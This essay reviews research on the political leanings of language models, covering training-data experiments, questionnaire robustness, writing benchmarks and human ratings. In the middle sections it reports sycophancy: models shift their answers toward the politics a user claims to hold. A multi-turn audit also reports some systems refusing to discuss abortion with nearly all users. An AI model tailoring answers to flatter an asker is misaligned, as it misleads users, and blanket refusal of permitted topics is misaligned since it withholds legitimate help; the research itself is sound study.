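Feng and colleagues conclude that left-leaning models are better at spotting hatred of minorities and right-leaning models are better at spotting hatred of dominant groups. The table fits the first claim better than the second, because the version trained on right-wing Reddit was the worst of the four at spotting hatred of men.

On false statements, accuracy was 88.8 per cent for the original RoBERTa, 88.6 after training on left-wing news and 86.0 after training on right-wing Reddit posts. The partisan versions were also stricter with sources from the other side. Both left-leaning versions labelled a false statement by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint as true, while both right-leaning versions labelled it as false. The reverse happened with a false statement by Trump about crime.

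Feng and colleagues kept the starting model, the settings and the later training the same, so apart from chance, the different texts must have caused the differences in both Political Compass scores and hate speech detection. The experiment does not show whether the texts affected detection by giving the models a political leaning. Right-wing news may simply mention Christians more often, which would help a model recognise insults to them even if it had no leaning. To test whether leaning affects detection, researchers would need to change a model's leaning without changing the subjects and vocabulary it learns from.

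The results may also not carry over to today's chatbots. RoBERTa and GPT-2 date from 2019, are far smaller than current models, and had no human-feedback tuning. Further training on purely partisan text also differs from original training on a mixture in which one side is somewhat more common. The experiment shows that political text can shift a model's political lean, but not how much of a modern chatbot's lean comes from its training text and how much from tuning.

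### Training text or tuning?

Researchers can compare base and tuned models by giving both the same questionnaire. Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political tests to 24 chat models and five base models, ten times each. The chat models averaged −3.69 on the economic axis of the Political Compass and −4.19 on the social axis, and most of the other tests also placed them left of centre. The exception was the Nolan Test, which classified most of them as centrists. The base models scored near the centre on almost every test.

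The base models' scores near the centre may not show that tuning creates the lean, because random answers also land near the centre on these tests, and the base models' scores were mostly indistinguishable from random ones. About 42 per cent of the base models' replies were unusable, even though the prompts pushed them to choose an option. Rozado used another model to classify the replies and checked a sample by hand. The model's labels matched the manual ones for 93 per cent of the chat models' replies but only 56 per cent of the base models'. Rozado therefore calls the base results inconclusive. A 2026 study by Labat and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026), found that newer base models' answers changed too much with the phrasing of the prompt for a survey to measure their bias.

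In the other experiment, Rozado used a few million words of text to tune GPT-3.5 into a left-wing and a right-wing version, and both moved in the intended direction on the tests. The text included articles and book extracts. It also included partisan answers that GPT-3.5 had written to political questions for the purpose, so part of the training closely resembled the tests. The experiment shows that a developer could cheaply give a model a political leaning. Rozado adds that it does not prove any developer did so on purpose, and suggests that instructions to raters or prevailing cultural norms could have the same effect unintentionally.

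Lerner and Yvon avoid questionnaires altogether. They measure how well a model predicts what parties have actually written and said, using perplexity. For a text of L pieces to which the model assigns probability P, this is

perplexity = 2^(−(1/L) × log₂ P)

If a model gave every piece of a text a probability of 1/20, its perplexity would be 20, and better predictions give a lower number. Perplexity works equally well on base and tuned models because measuring it doesn't require the model to answer questions. Lerner and Yvon applied perplexity and related measures to five base models and their tuned versions, using party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages.

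In manifestos in ten languages, the models usually predicted social democrats best and nationalists worst, but prediction did not get steadily worse from left to right. In speeches to the European Parliament, the largest base model had a perplexity of 17.7 for the Socialists and Democrats, 17.8 for the centre-right European People's Party, and 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, which Lerner and Yvon place near the right-hand end, but 21.0 for the Greens. The tuned models tended to produce worse translations for parties with higher perplexity.

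Tuning hardly changed which parties' speeches a model predicted well. Across the European groups, the perplexities of base and tuned versions had a correlation of at least 0.97, and Lerner and Yvon conclude that a model's political fairness comes from its original training. This seems right for prediction and translation, but tuning could change a model's stated opinions a great deal and still leave its perplexities in the same order. For example, a model trained on thousands of nationalist speeches could predict the next one well, yet give users answers that reject every claim in it.

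Researchers can also examine the training text directly for the few models whose developers publish it. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled six collections used to train three models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, and had language models label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. On average, only about 5 per cent of the documents used for initial training were labelled left- or right-leaning, and left-leaning ones were 1.7 to 2.6 times as common as right-leaning ones. In the two collections used to tune OLMo 3, documents with a leaning were rarer, but left-leaning ones were 6.3 and 4.5 times as common as right-leaning ones.

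The exact ratios are uncertain because Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on news articles, most of which had a leaning, whereas about 95 per cent of the training documents are neutral. If the classifier mislabelled even a few per cent of the neutral documents, they would make up a large part of those it counted as left- or right-leaning. The finding that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones is more secure, because a separate count of articles from left-wing and right-wing news outlets also found more from the left.

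Ceron and colleagues then compared the documents' positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state, with the models' own. To get usable answers from base models, they put each of 239 statements to every model 2,160 times, in 72 versions. With this much repetition, the base version of OLMo 3 did lean in the same direction as the tuned versions, though less strongly. This fits a possibility that Rozado had raised but could not test, that the lean is already in the original training text and only becomes visible once tuning has taught the model to answer coherently.

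The average correlation between the documents' positions and the models' was 0.88, but this is not strong evidence that models absorb the politics of their training text. Each correlation rests on only eight issues, and the collections used for original training are nearly identical in their politics, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. Falcon's answers would therefore probably match OLMo's training text about as well as its own, so the 0.88 figure cannot show that either model got its views from its own training text. Ceron and colleagues call the link associative rather than causal. To test whether it is causal, researchers would have to repeat Feng and colleagues' RoBERTa experiment with a model like OLMo 3, changing the political mix of the original training text and then tuning every version in the same way.

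## Whether the results hold when the wording, the asker or the task changes

Any explanation of a model's lean assumes that the lean is more than a product of the test. Röttger and colleagues examined this assumption for the Political Compass Test. They found 12 earlier studies that had given the test to language models. Ten used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three checked the results in any way beyond repeating the same prompt. In January 2024, Röttger and colleagues tested up to ten models, changing one part of the usual procedure at a time. They switched off random sampling, so any change in an answer had to come from the prompt.

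### Four experiments on the Political Compass

Röttger and colleagues first listed the questionnaire's four options without insisting that the model pick one. Every model often gave no valid answer. A version of Mistral 7B complied most, choosing an option for 75.8 per cent of the statements, while Llama 2 13B did so for 45.2 per cent. Three of the four GPT models never chose one, much as Narayanan and Kapoor had found with ChatGPT. Röttger and colleagues then read 100 of the invalid replies. Nearly all stressed that the model could not hold opinions, but only 6 per cent were refusals. The model argued for both sides in 63 per cent and for one side in 22 per cent, so some replies that a questionnaire cannot score still contain a leaning.

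They then added four forcing prompts, whose effects varied by model. The GPT-3.5 versions gave valid answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time, while the GPT-4 versions hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models followed a plain instruction to answer with the label, but stopped complying when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. Ranking models by ideology with a single forcing prompt therefore also measures how each model responds to that prompt.

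The third experiment used ten rewordings of the opening question and left the statements unchanged. GPT-3.5 scored (-1.5, -1.9) when asked how it "perceives" the statements and (-3.2, -4.4) when told to "state" its opinion, a shift of about 3 points. That is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own chart for 2020, but it is a less dramatic shift than the comparison suggests, because each axis is 20 points long and the website must have placed the two candidates close together. The changes in answers to single statements are more worrying. GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral on 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" and disagreed when asked for its "view".

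Finally, they asked the same two models to write blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts. GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. No statement changed in the other direction.

This one-way pattern suggests that the format affected how readily the models agreed with any statement. They may tend to agree when given a list of options, or to disagree when told to write an opinion piece. Röttger and colleagues labelled a sample of 200 free-text answers by hand, and 79 per cent disagreed with the statement. Either tendency could also explain why the models looked more right-wing and more libertarian in free text. A left-leaning model already rejects many right-wing statements in multiple choice, so most of the economic statements it can switch to rejecting are left-wing. On the social axis, agreeing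 with everything produces a mildly authoritarian score, so agreeing less tends to make the score more libertarian.

The free-text experiment covered only two models, and its prompts still differed from ordinary use because they demanded a clear stance. Röttger and colleagues recommend that researchers test models the way people are likely to use them in a particular application, run extensive robustness checks, and limit their claims to the setting they tested. Under the last recommendation, a researcher could report that GPT-3.5 takes left-wing positions when told to pick a side on these 62 statements, but not that GPT-3.5 is left-wing in general.

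### Position and direction

The critique is convincing about exact coordinates but less so about direction. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Hartmann and colleagues had found the same direction with three questionnaires, and Rozado with most of his 11 tests. These tests share a format, but a tendency to agree with statements is unlikely to explain the result, at least on the Political Compass. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) counted 36 statements where agreeing is the right-wing or authoritarian answer and 20 where it is the left-wing or libertarian one, so models that agree too readily should score too far to the right.

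Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested direction much more thoroughly in *Navigating the digital spectrum*. They gave the Political Compass to eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 300 configurations, which varied the language (14 in all), preamble, instruction, answer labels and order of the options. A model that always picks the first option in the standard order scores 4.36 points from the centre of the social axis, whatever the statements are about. Debevc and colleagues therefore averaged over four arrangements of labels and options, so that a model that chooses by position rather than content scores at the centre.

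Debevc and colleagues found that most of the models still leaned left and libertarian on average, although the instruction, language and answer format all considerably affected the scores. The smallest model scored exactly where a model that ignored the statements would, much like the base models in Rozado's tests. Scores also shifted systematically when a model wrote out its answer before choosing an option. The averages are a much better basis than a single run for claims about which way models lean, but they cover only two model families and one questionnaire.

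### Who the model takes the asker to be

A prompt can also tell a model something about the person who wrote it. This can affect its answers through sycophancy, a model's tendency to give the answer it infers the user wants. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 answers from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the Political Compass, a Pew quiz and 1,540 questions from the Pew surveys that Santurkar and colleagues had used, with the same distance measure. By default, all six models leaned left on all three sets of questions.

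They then took the 500 Pew questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most and put one sentence about the asker in front of each. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Stated asker | Questions on which the model is closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of the default |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

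When a conservative Republican asked, the share fell by 28 to 62 points, depending on the model. On the Political Compass, five of the six models, all but GPT-4o, moved to the right of centre.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the default lean is partly sycophancy towards an asker whom the models assume to be a progressive academic. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. They also asked which option the asker wanted to hear on the 30 most partisan questions. The models named the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time by default, 87 per cent for a progressive asker and 19 per cent for a conservative one.

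The shift towards the conservative asker was eight times as large as the shift towards the progressive one, by the paper's distance measure. Much of this difference probably comes from a ceiling effect. If a model is closer to Democrats on 75 per cent of the questions, that share can rise by at most 25 points but can fall by 75. The two shifts are much closer in size when each is measured as a fraction of the largest shift possible in its direction.

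A more serious objection is that the cue, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," resembles a persona prompt, so a model may treat it as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the shift, but argue that it cannot explain all of it. The models that leaned furthest left by default also shifted furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80), whereas they say a model committed to left-wing views should have shifted less. But a model playing a conservative would give roughly the same answers whatever its default, so one that started further left would also have further to move.

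The asymmetry also appears when models are plainly told to play a role, so it cannot settle the matter either. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) had seven open models take the Political Compass test while playing 200,000 invented characters. Describing the characters as right-wing authoritarians moved every model's answers in the intended direction, usually by more than describing them as left-wing libertarians did.

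The models' guesses about what the asker wants are better evidence for sycophancy, since the default prompt gives them no role to play. But a model might just name the answer it would give anyway. Törnberg and Schimmel also described the asker as a student doing homework, a retiree and an "ordinary American". These descriptions changed the models' average distance from Democrats by at most 0.035, compared with 0.47 for the conservative Republican on the same questions. The lean therefore does not seem to depend on the asker being a researcher. The experiment does show that a default score is a poor guide to the answers a self-declared conservative will get.

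In longer conversations, models differ in how they adapt to the user. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six systems in 7,500 multi-turn conversations, assigning the user's political identity at random and counting refusals as results in their own right. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user, Google's Gemma refused everyone, and Grok accommodated only conservatives. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems held the same position regardless of who was asking.

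### Writing tasks

Many people use chatbots to write things but rarely ask for a model's view on a list of statements, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from 1.77 million prompts that people had sent to chatbots. They extracted 212 political issues and 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", and worded each issue neutrally, positively and negatively. Combining the issues and templates produced 2,490,576 prompts. They tested eight models on a subset that used 1,000 of the templates. One of the eight, Llama 3.1 70B, also labelled every text on a five-point scale from "only pro" to "only con", with a separate label for refusals.

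With neutral wording, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70 per cent of the issues. GPT-4o mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues, and on 111 of those the stance was for or against rather than neutral. Some of the 111 are issues like domestic violence, on which few people want balance. But GPT-4o mini also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language, on which Americans are divided.

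To find out whether the stances were partisan, Röttger and colleagues compared the models with American voters on the 20 issues that also appear on iSideWith, a website where volunteers answer political questions. They scored both the models' texts and the voters from -1 to 1 on each issue by subtracting the share against from the share in favour. The models were closer to Democrats on 17 of the 20 issues, and their average distance was about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. The lean found with questionnaires therefore persists when models write freely without being told to take a side.

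The size of the lean is harder to interpret, because the study compares many texts by one model with the votes of many people. On the death penalty, Democrats were almost evenly split (-0.04), while the models scored around -0.5. A model that usually writes mildly critical texts gets the same score as a population with a large majority against. A text can also focus on a policy's drawbacks without calling for its abolition. Röttger and colleagues add that the 20 issues may not represent American politics as a whole.

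A similar test in Sweden had a different result. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six models before the Swedish election of 2026. According to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), the researchers used 107 issues and 77 writing tasks and collected about 148,000 texts. The models did not clearly favour any party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT mostly wrote balanced texts, while Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender. The models were newer than those in *IssueBench*, but they were also measured against a different country's politics, and a text in the middle of Swedish politics may be well to the left in the United States.

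### Ratings by people on both sides

In all these tests, a researcher or a program decides which side a text favours. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, leave the decision to people who disagree about the issue. They define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally, and as highly as possible. Without the second condition, an answer that both sides disliked equally would count as neutral.

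They took 200 questions on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit, some calm and some heated, and had five models answer them. They also had GPT-5.4 write answers for each side, and a balanced answer with one paragraph per side. Each of 7,434 Americans stated a position on four issues and rated one answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. The average approval, from 0 to 1, was:

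| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Liberals rated the default answers from four of the five models higher than conservatives did. Conservatives rated the balanced answers almost as highly as liberals did, so the gap probably doesn't come from a lower opinion of AI writing in general. The lean varied by issue. On school vouchers, for instance, most of the default answers were more popular with conservatives.

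Grok's scores show why Stray and colleagues require high approval as well as equal approval. On average, liberals and conservatives approved of its answers almost equally, but it favoured liberals on some issues and conservatives on others. On most issues, some other answer did better with one side without doing worse with the other. A weakness of the definition is that people can approve of an inaccurate answer. Stray and colleagues therefore chose questions about values, but some participants objected to balance itself. One complained that a balanced answer on school vouchers had presented two sides where there was only one.

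### Conversations and their effect on voters

A moderate average can also hide strong positions in questionnaire-style tests. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters by giving the models the same bills, cases and survey questions. Many models looked moderate overall because their positions cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. The main results come from prompts that told the model to act as a legislator, judge or voter, but the conclusions largely held without the role.

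Aldahoul and colleagues then had voters discuss a policy issue with a model. When they told the model to argue for one side, it shifted voters' attitudes by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. Without that instruction, they detected no effect and could rule out the smallest effect they had registered in advance as meaningful. A model may therefore have a default lean that changes few minds in a single discussion, though the experiment does not show the effect of years of regular use.

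### Changing the language

The language of a question can also change which side a model takes in an international dispute. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions on 24 issues, most of them geopolitical. The model's stance stayed the same under every kind of prompt in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. Translating the question changed stances more than adding arguments or reversing the wording did, and the models tended to support the side whose language the question was in.

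The effect of language also depends on the subject. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026), which used 36,000 realistic writing prompts in English and Chinese, found that language mattered most on issues related to China, such as sovereignty and human rights. On American governance and foreign policy, whether the model came from the United States or China mattered more. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen-2.5 showed no clear shift between English, Spanish and French by default, but it did shift when told to answer as a supporter of certain Argentine political movements. Researchers therefore can't correct for language by adding a fixed number of points to a model's score.

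*Clash of Languages* (Wang, 2026) analysed about 74,000 passages from 11 models, in 16 languages and on 14 topics. For each combination of model, language and topic, Wang trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's passages in favour from those against, then measured where its neutral passages fell between the two. Language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation in this neutral point as the choice of model did. The method needs no human raters, but it measures neutrality against the model's own arguments, so the midpoint shifts if the model argues one side weakly.

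Wang checked whether the models argued both sides equally well, and graded 14.5 per cent of the pairs of opposing passages as uneven. Most of these pairs concerned gender, immigration and climate change. The imbalance went in the same direction for all 11 models. Some of it may not be political bias, because on climate change one side's case may be weaker simply because the evidence is against it.
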